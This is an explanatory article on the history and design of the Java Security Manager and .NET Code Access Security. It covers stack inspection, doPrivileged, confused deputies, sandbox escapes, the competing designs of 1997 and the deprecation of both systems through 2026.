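# The Deprecation of the Java Security Manager and .NET Code Access Security

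## Permissions inside a running program

The Java Security Manager and .NET Code Access Security (CAS) gave different pieces of code different rights within one running program. Sun Microsystems shipped the Security Manager with Java 1.0 in 1996, and Microsoft shipped CAS with its .NET Framework in 2002. When code tried to open a file or a network connection, both systems checked the code that had led to the request, and the request failed if some of that code lacked the right. Microsoft withdrew CAS in stages from 2010. OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, deprecated the Security Manager in 2021, warning developers to stop relying on it, and disabled it in version 24 of the Java Development Kit (JDK) in 2025. Developers who let AI systems write and run code must now decide where to limit that code, and these two systems offer decades of experience with placing the limits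 inside the program.

An operating system runs a program as a process, which has its own memory and access rights. The rights normally come from the user who started it. Suppose a user adds another company's spelling checker to a Java document editor that loads plug-ins. The spelling checker needs to read its dictionaries in `/opt/editor/dict`, but it doesn't need the network or the user's tax return. The editor needs both because it downloads its own updates and opens whatever documents the user picks. Once the editor has loaded the plug-in, the two share one process and the user's full rights, so the spelling checker could read the tax return and send it anywhere.

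### How the runtime tells one piece of code from another

Ordinary Java code can reach the disk only by calling the class library, the ready-made code that comes with the platform. The library then passes the request to the operating system. Oracle's *Java SE Platform Security Architecture*, the official account of the design, treats it as essential that files, the network, the screen and the keyboard be accessible only through system code. A check there applies to all code that tries to open a file. Java 1.0 had only eight packages of library code, which made it feasible to write the checks in by hand, according to OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), the proposal that deprecated the Security Manager. But every path to a resource needs its own check. *Extensible Security Architectures for Java* (Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues, 1997) warned that any sensitive class without one offers a way around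 all the others.

The check must also identify which code is making the request. It relies partly on the class loader, the component that brings compiled code into the running program one class at a time (a class is Java's basic unit of code). Each class keeps a reference to the loader that brought it in, so the runtime, the software that executes the program, can distinguish the plug-in's classes from those of the editor and the platform.

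The rest comes from the call stack, the runtime's record of the calls in progress. When the editor calls the plug-in, the runtime adds an entry, or frame, for the plug-in's method. When the plug-in then calls the library to open a dictionary, the runtime adds another. It removes each frame when that frame's method returns. Every frame refers to the class whose code is running in it, so the library can determine during the request that the spelling checker is among the callers.

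The remaining step is to state what the spelling checker may do. A permission is an object that names an operation on a resource. In Java, `FilePermission("/opt/editor/dict/-", "read")` covers reading every file below that directory, and therefore implies permission to read `/opt/editor/dict/english.txt`. The notation is easy to get wrong because a single character changes what the permission covers. With `*` in place of the hyphen, it covers only files directly in the directory, and with neither, it covers listing the files but not reading them.

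A policy is the set of rules that determine which code receives which permissions. A piece of code's grant set is all the permissions it has received. Java groups classes that share an origin, and therefore a grant set, into a protection domain. In the example, a sensible policy would grant the spelling checker that one file permission and the editor many more. The spelling checker would then be partially trusted code, meaning code with some permissions but not all, and programmers would say it runs in a sandbox. The policy would also follow the principle of least privilege, under which code should have only the permissions it needs for its task. According to Wallach and colleagues, this principle stops accidental mistakes from becoming security problems.

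### The confused deputy

The library checks the whole stack because checking only its immediate caller would let a plug-in misuse the editor's permissions. Suppose the editor offers plug-ins a function that saves a log under a file name they choose, and the spelling checker passes it the name of the user's tax return. The library's immediate caller is the editor, which has permission to write the file, so the log would overwrite the tax return.

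Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an accident of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had given a compiler the right to write files in its own directory to keep statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the company lost its billing information. Hardy argues that the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong only when the compiler was given the extra right. The compiler held authority from both its user and its own installation, and had no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. In the now standard sense, a confused deputy is trusted code that is induced by less trusted code to misuse its own permissions.

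Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object it names. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a user without a ticket for the billing file could not have directed output to it.

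Java and .NET adopted stack inspection, which allows an operation only if every caller checked on the stack has the required permission. The check starts with the most recent caller and stops early if it reaches one that has taken responsibility for the callers before it. In the example, the spelling checker is still on the stack below the editor's log function, so the write fails.

The exception for vouching exists because trusted code often has to do things that its callers are not allowed to do. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), the proposal that disabled the Security Manager, gives the example of an application that has no permission to read files but calls Java's date and time library, which must read the JDK's time-zone database from a file. The library therefore makes a privilege assertion (`doPrivileged` in Java, `Assert` in .NET), which stops the inspection before it reaches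 the library's callers. This is harmless as long as only the library decides which file it opens. If a caller can influence that choice, it can misuse the library's permissions, as happened with Hardy's compiler.

### Why the checks depend on type safety

Memory safety means that code can access only memory that belongs to objects it may use. For example, it cannot read past the end of an array. Type safety means that code can use each value only as its type allows. For example, code cannot use a number as a reference to an object in memory, and code outside a class cannot access the class's private fields. Java's compiler applies these rules, but an attacker can write bytecode, the compiled form of a Java program, without using the compiler. The runtime therefore runs a bytecode verifier on code as it loads and makes further checks, such as array bounds checks, during execution.

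All in-language enforcement, where the runtime and libraries restrict the code that uses them, depends on these rules because the policy, the grant sets and the Security Manager are in the same memory as the plug-in. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* describes the usual check in Java library code. The code first fetches the current Security Manager, and if the result is null, Java's value for "no object", it skips the check. Whether hundreds of checks run therefore depends on one reference in memory.

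Suppose a flaw in the verifier lets the spelling checker treat an object of one class as an object of another. The second class has a public field at the same position in memory as a private field in the first, so the spelling checker can change the private field by writing to the public one. From there it can eventually reach the reference to the Security Manager, set it to null, and read the tax return without permission. This is a sandbox escape, an attack in which restricted code gains permissions it was not granted. Wallach and colleagues mention an early one by a researcher named Hopwood, which combined a bug in Java's handling of interfaces with a shared public variable to break the type system and bypass the security checks.

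The type rules do not cover two other routes, native code and speculative execution. Native code, such as a library written in C, runs directly on the processor without being examined by the verifier, so permission to load it can amount to permission to do anything. The Security Manager could block the loading of native code, but OpenJDK concedes that it could do nothing about attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions ahead of time on a guess and leaves traces of data that the program should not have been able to read.

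Type safety is not enough even when it holds. Wallach and colleagues observe that memory protection stops hostile code from reading the state of a graphical interface directly, but not from tricking the interface code into returning the same information, which might include a password as the user types it.

### Malicious code and honest mistakes

OpenJDK distinguishes two threats that the Security Manager was supposed to address: malicious intent, especially in code from elsewhere, and accidental vulnerabilities, especially in local code. For the spelling checker, the first threat is an author who wants the tax return. The second is a mistake by an honest author, whose plug-in lets one dictionary include another by file name without checking the name. An attacker can then circulate a dictionary that names the tax return as a file to include, and the plug-in copies the contents into its word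 list, where they may leak.

A policy that lets the plug-in read only its own directory would stop both threats, but defending against each requires very different things. A malicious author chooses every instruction and can search the whole runtime for a flaw, so enforcement has to be close to perfect, though the policy can be crude. Java 1.0 denied applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded and ran, all access to files and let them connect only to the machine they came from. These rules limited useful applets, but nobody had to study an applet to write the rules.

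When the code isn't malicious, an attacker often controls only the data, and even an imperfect barrier limits the damage. The policy is difficult to write, though, because someone must find out every permission that the program and its libraries need to keep working.

Browsers put the applet sandbox into wide use, and attackers tried to escape it until Java dropped support for applets, which removed most of that threat. The Security Manager was hardly tried against vulnerabilities in local code. It was always off by default for programs started from the command line, and Mullan and Buckley report that most of the few applications that turned it on granted all permissions to their own code. They were arguing for removal, and they report this from experience without giving a count, but OpenJDK had already concluded three years earlier that accidental vulnerabilities in local code were "almost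 impossible to address" with the Security Manager.

### Enforcement from outside the process

Out-of-process isolation restricts a whole process from the outside. Containers do this by packaging an application with its dependencies and running it separately from others on the same operating system. Hypervisors run several operating systems on one machine, each in its own virtual machine. Linux's seccomp feature limits the requests a process can make to the operating system. Mullan and Buckley recommend such tools for all applications, including Java ones, and note that these tools can stop code from sending data out over the network.

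Operating systems and containers have less information than the runtime. When a spelling-checker plug-in opens the user's tax return, the operating system receives a read request from the editor's process, acting for the user, and has no record of which library made the call. A container around the editor must allow access to the user's documents and the update server because the editor needs them, so the plug-in gets access to both. The runtime has the call stack, so it can refuse the plug-in's requests while allowing the editor's.

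Isolation from outside the process has a stronger basis because it relies on the operating system and the processor's memory protection, neither of which depends on Java's type rules. An attacker who breaks type safety inside the editor controls the process but still has to get past the limits the operating system places on it.

The editor's developers could have both advantages by running the spelling checker in a separate process with its own limits. In the 1990s that looked far too slow. Wallach and colleagues timed an empty call between two software components on a 180 MHz Windows machine. It took 0.2 microseconds when both components were in one process and 230 microseconds when they were in separate processes. They then counted how often two sets of Java programs crossed between more trusted and less trusted code, and found roughly 30,000 crossings per second of processor time. At 230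 microseconds each, the crossings would add six to eight seconds to every second of useful work.

Wallach and colleagues warned that the estimate mixed measurements from different machines. It also assumed that nobody would restructure the programs to cross less often. Developers who use hardware protection do restructure their programs, for example by bundling many calls into one. A spelling checker would cross far less often if it received a whole page at a time instead of each word. Wallach and colleagues accepted that restructuring could offset the slowdown, but it would take more development time and make the result harder for others to maintain.

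### Main events, 1996 to 2026

- **1996:** Sun releases Java 1.0 with the Security Manager and the applet sandbox.
- **1997:** Java 1.1 introduces signed applets, which run with the rights of local code if the user's system trusts the signer.
- **1998:** Java 1.2 extends permission checks from applets to all Java programs.
- **2002:** Microsoft releases the .NET Framework 1.0 with CAS.
- **2010:** Microsoft turns off machine-wide CAS policy by default in .NET Framework 4.
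- **2016:** Microsoft releases .NET Core 1.0, a new cross-platform version of .NET, without CAS.
- **2017:** Java 9 deprecates the Applet API, the library classes for writing applets.
- **2018:** Oracle, which had taken over Sun, removes the browser plug-in that ran applets from its JDK 11.
- **2020:** Microsoft marks most CAS classes as obsolete in .NET 5.
- **2021:** OpenJDK deprecates the Security Manager for removal in Java 17.
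- **2022:** Java 18 stops programs from installing a Security Manager while they run, unless the user has allowed it.
- **November 2024:** OpenJDK schedules the permanent disabling of the Security Manager for JDK 24, as Inside Java's *JEP targeted to JDK 24* (2024) announces.
- **March 2025:** JDK 24 appears, and the Security Manager no longer works.
- **March 2026:** JDK 26 removes the Applet API, according to Oracle's *JDK 26 Release Notes*.
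- **September 2026:** Oracle releases JDK 27. None of the nine enhancement proposals listed in Inside Java's *The Arrival of Java 27!* (2026) removes the Security Manager's remaining classes, a step that Oracle has planned for a future release.

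## From the applet sandbox to three rival designs, 1995 to 1997

Sun released the Java language in mid-1995 as part of HotJava, a web browser written in Java, and Netscape soon licensed it for version 2.0 of its Navigator browser. A web page could now contain an applet that ran when a user opened the page. Sun's *HotJava: The Security Story* describes one of the dangers, which was that an applet might send a user's files out through a firewall, the barrier between an organisation's network and the internet.

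Sun responded with the sandbox, which divided code by origin. The runtime completely trusted code from certain directories on the user's machine and did not trust code from the network at all. In Navigator 2.0, an applet could not read or write any file, and it was supposed to connect only to the machine it came from. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) found in *Java Security* that HotJava's early test version instead asked the user to approve most file access, and that the Windows 95 edition let applets write to the temporary directory without asking. HotJava's developers had also added their checks case by case. Sun then moved these decisions into the SecurityManager class, which Netscape adopted too. The class library had only eight packages, so Sun's programmers had few places that needed checks.

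### Finding the applet on the stack

The Security Manager had to determine whether a request came from an applet. Local classes came from a special system loader, so in principle the Security Manager could search the call stack for a class from any other loader and refuse the request if it found one.

That rule refuses some harmless requests. Suppose an applet asks the library to display text, and the library has to open a font file to do so. The search would refuse to let the library open the file because the applet is on the stack. The applet should still not be able to open the same file itself, because it could alter the file and spoil the display for other programs.

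Sun's programmers distinguished such cases by counting the method calls between the Security Manager and the nearest applet class. The Security Manager compared this count, called the "ClassLoader depth", with a number written into the code. For example, an applet that opened a file directly might be three calls away and one that displayed text might be six, so the code would refuse at three and allow at six. If a library programmer added one helper method, every count through that method grew by one, and the check could give the wrong answer. In *Java Security Architecture Revisited*, Li Gong, who joined Sun in 1996 and led the redesign of Java's security, blames this arrangement for many security holes.

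Gong concluded that programmers should declare what their code is meant to do, because a runtime cannot infer it. Netscape took a step in this direction in Navigator 3.0, which used what *Securing Java* (McGraw and Felten, 1999) describes as a simple form of stack inspection. The runtime labelled each stack frame as system code or untrusted code, and system code could set a flag on its own frame before a sensitive operation. The runtime then searched the stack from the newest frame to the oldest, allowing access if it reached a flagged frame first and refusing if it reached an untrusted frame first. For instance, system code set the flag when an applet tried to open a file from the browser's cache, but not when it tried to open other files on the disk.

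### Early flaws in the sandbox

The rules for applets were crude, but the programmers still made mistakes enforcing them. To check that an applet connected only to its home machine, the runtime looked up the network addresses of the home machine and the machine it was connecting to, and allowed the connection if the two lists had an address in common. An attacker who ran the name server for his own domain could make it return the addresses of both his own machine and one inside the victim's network. Dean and colleagues demonstrated the flaw with an applet that used an old hole in a mail program to run commands on another machine.

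They also found a way for an applet to create its own class loader. Sun had tried to prevent this with a check in the ClassLoader constructor, the code that runs when a program creates a class loader. The check raised an error if an applet was the caller. Java's compiler rejected programs that caught the error and carried on, but the bytecode verifier accepted them. With its own class loader, an applet could make one class name refer to different classes in different places, which broke type safety and gave it access to private variables. Sun and Netscape had already patched the name-server flaw, but this attack reopened it.

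Dean and colleagues concluded that the Security Manager was not a true reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is simple enough to verify. If programmers forgot to call the Security Manager, the runtime allowed the operation. An applet that broke type safety could change the Security Manager's variables. Java also had no precise formal definition to verify it against.

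### Why the designers stayed inside one process

Developers of legitimate applets complained instead that they could not write a program such as a word processor, because an applet could not open or save the user's documents. Java 1.1 let signed applets do so, but only by giving them all the rights of local code. Wallach and colleagues compared three ways to give different programs different rights. All three kept the applet, the class library and the browser in one process.

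They stayed inside the process for portability and speed. Browsers had to run on many operating systems, some of which did not give an ordinary program the control over hardware memory protection that a browser would need. Their timings also implied that Java programs spent only about 0.5% of their time crossing between more trusted and less trusted code, but would have taken seven to nine times as long if every crossing had used hardware protection.

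The crossing rate behind this estimate came from a standard benchmark and 29 of Sun's sample programs. Wallach and colleagues considered it too low for newer versions of Java because they had used an interpreter. A runtime that translated bytecode into machine code would run the same programs faster, so they would make more crossings each second.

However, the slowdown depends on where the boundary is. Library classes have more rights than applets, so the count included every call from an applet into the library. Many of these calls, such as those that process text, need nothing from outside the program. If the applet had its own copy of the library in its own process, these calls would be as fast as before. Only requests for outside resources, such as files and network connections, would have to cross the boundary. At 230 microseconds per call between processes, 100 such requests per second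 would take 23 milliseconds of each second, or about 2%. The published counts do not separate these requests from the rest. The sevenfold to ninefold slowdown therefore applies to hardware boundaries between the components of a program, and the slowdown from a boundary around a whole program remained unmeasured.

### Three ways to limit an applet to one directory

In all three designs, a person or company vouches for a piece of code by digitally signing it, and the browser looks up the signer in its policy to determine what the code may do. The designs differ in how they enforce those limits. Suppose the spelling checker is now an applet that saves the words its user adds, and the policy lets it write only to `/home/ann/words`. Wallach and colleagues give code samples mainly for reading files, but the same constructions work for writing.

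In a capability system, the browser gives the applet an object that represents the directory. This object holds two private values: the path `/home/ann/words` and a reference to a more powerful object that can open any file. When the applet asks for `list.txt`, the directory object puts the path in front of the name and passes the request to the more powerful object. The applet cannot read the private reference, and it cannot create its own powerful object because the constructor isn't public. The system therefore doesn't need to search the stack. The obstacle was Java's existing library, which let any code ask for any file by name. Sun would have had to close all those routes, and programmers would have had to rewrite the code that used them.

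Extended stack introspection is stack inspection with many separate permissions, and it doesn't change the library's interface. Code that wants to use a protected resource first calls `enablePrivilege`. If the policy allows it, the runtime marks the calling method's stack frame, and the mark disappears when the method returns. Before the library opens a file, it calls `checkPrivilege`, which searches the stack from the newest frame to the oldest. It allows access if it reaches a frame with the matching mark, and refuses if it first reaches a frame whose code is not allowed to use the resource.

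To limit the spelling checker, a trusted developer would write a small file service that enables its own privilege and adds `/home/ann/words` to every file name. When the applet saves through the service, the search finds the service's mark before reaching the applet's frame, so the write succeeds. If the applet tries to open a file directly, the search reaches the applet's frame without finding a mark, so the attempt fails. Netscape and Microsoft also supported permissions with parameters, such as a file name, so a policy could depend on the exact file without a separate service.

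The order of the search also defeats what Wallach and colleagues call luring attacks, in which trusted code with an enabled privilege is tricked into calling untrusted code. Such calls are common in Java because the library's graphical interface code calls back into applets. During such a call, the applet's frame is newer than the mark, so the search reaches the applet first and denies access.

Name space management changes which classes an applet can name. When an applet refers to `java.io.File`, its class loader decides which class that name stands for. Wallach and colleagues wrote a class loader for Microsoft's Internet Explorer 3.0 that gave an applet the real class, a substitute or nothing, depending on who had signed the applet. The spelling checker would receive a substitute that puts `/home/ann/words` in front of every path, and it could not name the original. The policy would need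 a substitute for every class that can open files, so missing one would be dangerous. The system took 4,500 lines of Java, mostly for the user interface, and needed no change to the Java virtual machine, the part of the runtime that executes bytecode. But the sample substitute still had to search the call stack to find out whose directory to use.

In each design, the limit depends on a few lines of code that join a directory to a file name. Unless those lines handle the two dots, a request for `../taxes.pdf` would reach the directory above `/home/ann/words`. Wallach and colleagues note in their code comments that the samples do not handle them.

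### How the designs compared

Wallach and colleagues took most of their criteria for judging the designs from Saltzer and Schroeder, and added speed, compatibility and calls between machines. They discussed each criterion without giving scores.

| Criterion | Capabilities | Stack inspection | Name space management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Simple until someone adds control over sharing | Complex changes to the virtual machine | Possibly the simplest |
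| Refusal by default | Very good | Good, except in Microsoft's version | Good |
| Control over passing rights on | Poor | Excellent | Potentially good, but the library gets in the way |
| Least privilege | Code can drop rights or pass on only a few | A right ends with the method that enabled it | Nobody can withdraw a right after linking |
| Tracing misuse | Unreliable if a capability leaks | The runtime can log each use of `enablePrivilege` | Signers are generally unknown while code runs |
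| Added cost while running | None | Highest of the three | None |
| Existing applets | Need a new library interface | Run unchanged | Run unchanged |
| Calls between machines | Extend naturally | Might help to show who is behind a request | Similar to existing directory services |

The main objection to capabilities was that programs could pass them to other programs. If the spelling checker can pass an object to another applet, it can also pass its directory object, and the runtime cannot prevent this. Every program that receives a capability must therefore protect it, and a browser may run programs from an unlimited number of authors. Designers of earlier systems had tied capabilities to particular holders, but in Java this would have required searching the stack or restricting how applets communicate.

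Stack inspection avoids this because a program cannot read the marks on the stack or pass them to another program. But its advantage is smaller than the table suggests. The library checked the stack when code opened a file, not at each later read or write. This reduced the overhead, but it also made an open file a capability. If the spelling checker passed its open word list to another applet, that applet could write to it without a check. Wallach and colleagues acknowledged such leaks and replied that the general right to open files would still be contained.

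None of the designs made permissions easier for users to understand. All three needed someone to decide which signers to trust, and Wallach and colleagues expected users who saw too many security dialogs to click "OK" without reading them. Asking before an applet started would stop it from training users to do this with a series of fake dialogs, but users would have to decide before they had tried the applet. If the question came later, someone might work for an hour and then find that the applet could not save. Netscape asked when an applet requested a right, and Microsoft asked before loading the code, using a list of rights in the code's signature. Wallach and colleagues suggested bundles of permissions with familiar names, such as "typical game privileges", and policies set by an organisation's administrators.

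They found weaknesses in all three designs and recommended a hybrid. They considered capabilities suitable only for programs that did not expect Java's standard library interface. They worried that new language features such as reflection, which lets a program look up and call methods while it runs, would undermine name space management. Stack inspection was reasonably secure, but its complexity troubled them, and it depended on details of Sun's virtual machine. The hybrid would use name space management to place checks between applets and the library, stack inspection to reduce the rights of old system code without rewriting it, and capabilities for calls between machines. They left how to build it for future research.

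### Why stack inspection won

Netscape and Microsoft had already put stack inspection into version 4.0 of their browsers when Wallach and colleagues presented their comparison in October 1997, and Sun was working on a similar design. McGraw and Felten attribute the choice to demand for more flexible policies than the sandbox allowed. That demand explains why the companies replaced the sandbox, but not why they chose stack inspection, since name space management and capabilities would also have allowed more flexible policies.

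Compatibility better explains the choice among the three. If the search reached the end of the stack without finding a reason to refuse a request, Microsoft allowed it, and Sun later did the same. Trusted Java applications could therefore use their rights without calling `enablePrivilege`. Netscape refused such requests, which was safer, but it had only applets to support.

Stack inspection also extended an existing Java mechanism. Gong and Schemers, in *Implementing Protection Domains in the Java Development Kit 1.2*, point out that earlier versions already searched the stack for applets, so the new search was not inherently slower. They report introducing the new design without changing the virtual machine or making incompatible changes to the library's interface. This seems to contradict the "complex changes to the virtual machine" that Wallach and colleagues expected. But Gong and Schemers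 also moved the record of privileged frames into C code for speed, and Gong later wrote that the runtime's compilers had to follow new security rules when optimising programs. The changes therefore affected the engineers who maintained the runtime more than the programmers who used Java.

Gong's account of the alternatives Sun did not adopt supports this explanation. In a 2011 talk, *Practical Implications of Java/JVM/JRE*, he described a design he had worked on with Balfanz, one of Wallach's co-authors, in which separate processes could have different security policies. Sun rejected it because it departed too far from the existing JDK and would have disrupted existing code. Erlingsson and Schneider proposed inserting checks into programs themselves, which could have supported a wider range of policies, but their proposal came too late for Sun to evaluate fully.

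Sun included a class called GuardedObject, which wraps a resource together with the permission needed to use it. Programs could pass the wrapped object around freely, and the class checked the permission only when code tried to use the resource. Gong explained that Sun's own library did not use the class because it was alien to programmers accustomed to calling the Security Manager.

Sun and Netscape meanwhile disagreed over whose version of Java security should become standard. Netscape regarded Java mainly as part of the browser, while Sun wanted a design that would also suit servers and other programs. The presidents of Netscape and JavaSoft, Sun's Java division, asked IBM to make a binding decision. After months of examining and scoring the code, IBM announced on 15 October 1997 that it had chosen JavaSoft's design. This account comes from Gong, who led the winning side. Both companies'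 designs used stack inspection, so IBM did not compare it with capabilities or name spaces. Sun released its design in Java 1.2 the following year.

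## Stack inspection in Java 1.2 and what it guarantees

Java 1.2 ended the rule that code installed on the user's machine is always trusted. A policy could now restrict a local application, or one library inside it, as tightly as an applet from the web. Java 1.2 also added a single method, `checkPermission`, that accepted any permission object, including instances of classes that application developers had written. Previously, each new kind of permission had needed a new method in the SecurityManager class.

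### From origin to grant set

When a class loader brings in a class, it records the class's code source, which consists of the location the class came from and the certificates of anyone who signed it. The runtime finds the policy rules that match the code source and puts the class in a protection domain with the permissions from those rules. A rule for the spelling checker could look like this:

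```
grant codeBase "file:/opt/editor/plugins/spell.jar" {
    permission java.io.FilePermission "/opt/editor/dict/-", "read";
};
```

All the classes in `spell.jar` share one domain. The editor's classes have another, and Java's own library classes belong to a system domain with all permissions. During a check, the runtime looks up a stack frame's class, then the class's domain, then the domain's grant set.

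A policy can name a permission whose class the runtime has not loaded yet. According to Oracle, the runtime looks for the class when a check needs it, and treats the permission as never granted if it cannot find the class. The policy affects only operations that include a permission check, so protection domains do not separate pieces of code from each other. The spelling checker can still call the editor's public methods and exchange objects with it.

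### How checkPermission searches the stack

Before the library opens a file, it creates an object for the permission that the operation needs and passes it to `checkPermission`. The search then works as follows:

```
checkPermission(p):
    for each frame on the stack, newest first:
        if the frame's protection domain lacks p:
            throw a security exception
        if the frame has called doPrivileged:
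            return                      // allowed
    for each domain in the context inherited from the parent thread:
        if the domain lacks p:
            throw a security exception
    return                              // allowed
```

The search tests a frame's own permissions before it looks for a call to `doPrivileged`, so code can use the call to enable only permissions it already holds. If the spelling checker calls `doPrivileged` and then tries to read the tax return, the search fails at the spelling checker's own frame, which lacks that permission. However, a call to `doPrivileged` enables all of the calling code's permissions. Abadi and Fournet (2003) point out in *Access Control based on Execution History* that earlier Java systems and .NET let code enable permissions individually.

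The second loop is needed because every thread, or separate line of execution within a program, has its own call stack. Without that loop, the spelling checker could start a thread whose first method was library code that deleted a file, and the new stack would contain no frame from the spelling checker. When one thread creates another, Java 1.2 therefore takes a snapshot of the domains that a check in the parent thread would have examined. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) reports that Microsoft's system also passed on the parent's state, while a new thread in Netscape's system began with no privileges enabled.

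Oracle's rule of thumb for the search is that a thread has only the permissions shared by every protection domain it has traversed, unless some code has called `doPrivileged`. The search covers only calls still in progress and the inherited snapshot. It therefore leaves a gap in the protection by omitting the domains of code that has already returned, which the rule, taken literally, would include.

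### A plug-in asks for the time

Suppose the spelling checker records when the user added a word. It calls `LocalDateTime.now()`, the call that Mullan and Buckley use as their example in JEP 486, and the date library has to read a time-zone file. Somewhat simplified, the stack looks like this when the library tries to open the file:

| Frame, newest first | What the code is doing | Protection domain | May it read the time-zone file? |
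|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening the file | System | Yes |
| 2 | Loading the time-zone rules | System | Yes |
| 3 | Running `LocalDateTime.now()` | System | Yes |
| 4 | Adding a word to the dictionary | Spelling checker | No |
| 5 | Handling the user's click | Editor | Yes |

If the library does not use `doPrivileged`, the search passes frames 1, 2 and 3 and throws an exception at frame 4, before it reaches the editor's frame. The spelling checker's developer requested only the time, but gets an error about a file he doesn't know about.

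The library's author can prevent this by wrapping the read in frame 2:

```java
byte[] rules = AccessController.doPrivileged(
    (PrivilegedAction<byte[]>) () -> read("/opt/java/lib/tzdb.dat"));
```

Now the search passes frame 1 and reaches frame 2, which has the permission and has called `doPrivileged`. The search stops there and allows the read without examining the spelling checker's frame.

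A small change turns the library into a confused deputy. Suppose it has a public method that takes a time zone name from the caller, appends it to `/opt/java/lib/zones/`, reads that file inside `doPrivileged` and returns the contents. The spelling checker passes `../../../../home/ann/taxes.pdf` as the name. The search again stops at frame 2, and the spelling checker receives the tax return. Every frame that the search examined had permission to read the file, and the stack does not record which code chose the name.

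Only the library's author can close this hole, for example by comparing the name with a list of known zones before calling `doPrivileged`. Attackers later found similar mistakes in Java's own library. *From Stack Inspection to Access Control* (Besson, Blanc and colleagues, 2004) describes a tool to help find such mistakes in Java and .NET libraries. Given a set of libraries and the permissions that unknown, possibly hostile code will have, the tool works out which calls can lead to which others under those permissions. A reviewer can then query the result for possible defects. Besson and colleagues ran the tool on large existing .NET libraries.

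### How permissions spread to callers

Many library authors never call `doPrivileged`, so any code that calls their libraries needs the same permissions. Suppose the editor's plug-ins share a library that reports crashes to a server, and the library connects without calling `doPrivileged`. Stack inspection examines every frame, so the spelling checker and the editor also need permission to connect to the server.

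The same holds along a whole chain of calls. Let N(c) be the permissions that the operations in a piece of code c need, and let U(d) be the permissions that another piece of code d needs but does not cover with `doPrivileged`. If c calls d, its grant set must contain

N(c) ∪ U(d).

The callers of c also need any permission that c requires but does not cover with its own `doPrivileged`. The main program calls everything else, directly or indirectly, so it may need almost every permission that any library uses.

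This works against least privilege. The administrator gives the spelling checker permission to connect to the crash server only so that the library will work, but the spelling checker can then open its own connection and send any data without going through the library. The policy still limits it to one server, but its own task does not require sending data out.

A library author therefore has to decide when to use `doPrivileged`, usually without knowing what policy an administrator will apply. If he uses it too rarely, his callers need extra permissions or their programs fail. If he uses it carelessly, he creates a confused deputy. Fournet and Gordon (2002), in *Stack Inspection*, observe that programmers notice the first mistake sooner, because it causes an unexpected exception in the middle of a computation. A security breach is potentially much worse but harder to describe in advance.

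### Stack inspection as a proof

Critics considered stack inspection ad hoc and dependent on details of the Java implementation. Wallach and Felten responded by translating it into a logic that Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin had designed for access control between computers. In this logic, "P says s" means that P supports the statement s. "P speaks for Q" means that P has at least Q's authority, so Q supports whatever P says. Ok(T) means that access to a resource T is allowed.

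Wallach and Felten give each stack frame a set of statements. When one frame calls another, the new frame receives the caller's statements with "the caller says" in front of each. In Sun's version, the oldest frame starts with Ok(T) for every resource. If E is the editor, P the plug-in, L the date library and TZ the time-zone file, the statements develop like this when nobody calls `doPrivileged`:

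```
editor:          Ok(TZ)
plug-in:         E says Ok(TZ)
date library:    P says E says Ok(TZ)
file code:       L says P says E says Ok(TZ)
```

Under the policy, L and E speak for TZ because they have permission to read the file. P lacks that permission, so it does not speak for TZ. The runtime can derive Ok(TZ) from the last line only if every name before Ok(TZ) speaks for TZ, so P blocks the proof. When the library calls `doPrivileged`, it adds its own Ok(TZ). The file code then also has "L says Ok(TZ)", and because L speaks for TZ, the proof succeeds without P.

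Wallach and Felten describe a procedure that looks for such proofs. They prove that it always finishes, that it gives the same answers as Java's stack search, and that a proof exists in the logic whenever the procedure allows access. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the procedure finds every proof that exists. If the conjecture is false, Java may refuse some legitimate requests, but every request it allows will still have a proof in the logic.

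This result counters the criticism that stack inspection is arbitrary, but it does not rule out confused deputies. When the date library opens the tax return inside `doPrivileged`, it in effect says, in the logic, that reading the tax return is allowed. The library speaks for the tax return because it may read every file, so the proof is valid. Wallach and Felten acknowledge this limit of the logic, noting that a speaker can make a false statement carelessly or maliciously.

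### Passing the security state as an argument

The logic also led to another way of running the checks. Reordering or repeating the names in a statement does not affect the result, so a program with finitely many pieces of code and resources can have only finitely many security states. Wallach and Felten proposed giving every method an extra argument that holds the current state, which they called security-passing style.

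A tool can add the argument by rewriting a program's bytecode as it loads. The rewritten program is ordinary Java, so it runs on any Java virtual machine, even one without support for stack inspection. To check a permission, the library reads the argument instead of searching the stack. Wallach and Felten published the idea while they were still building the tool. *SAFKASI*, a later paper by Wallach, Appel and Felten, developed the idea further.

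The same idea extends to calls between computers. The caller's machine sends its security state over an encrypted connection, and the receiving machine prefixes every statement with "the caller's machine says". A dishonest machine can send any statements, but they have no effect unless the receiver's policy trusts that machine with the resource.

A stack search requires no work until a check occurs, and then takes longer the deeper the stack is. Security-passing style does a little work at each call, which makes the check itself quick. Fournet and Gordon judged that searching on demand appeared more efficient. A year later, Abadi and Fournet concluded from other researchers' experimental implementations that the two methods could be equally fast, but Sun kept the stack search.

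### Optimisations that change the answer

Compilers routinely change how a program uses the stack. One common optimisation is inlining, in which the compiler saves a call by copying the body of a short method into the method that calls it. The short method then has no stack frame of its own. In most languages nobody can observe the difference, but under stack inspection a missing frame can change the result of a permission check.

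If the compiler copies a method of the spelling checker into the editor, the copied code runs in the editor's frame with the editor's permissions, so the spelling checker could read the tax return. If the compiler instead copies the date library's `doPrivileged` code into the spelling checker, the code loses the library's permissions, and a harmless request for the time fails. Fournet and Gordon conclude that a compiler cannot in general inline code across components before it knows the policy.

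Tail calls cause a similar problem. When a method's last action is to call another method, a compiler can reuse the first method's frame for the second. Functional programs often use such calls to loop, and without this optimisation their stacks can grow very deep. Fournet and Gordon give an example in which an applet's last action is to call a trusted function that displays a secret file. The check normally fails because the applet is on the stack, but the optimisation removes the applet's frame before the check, so the function displays the file.

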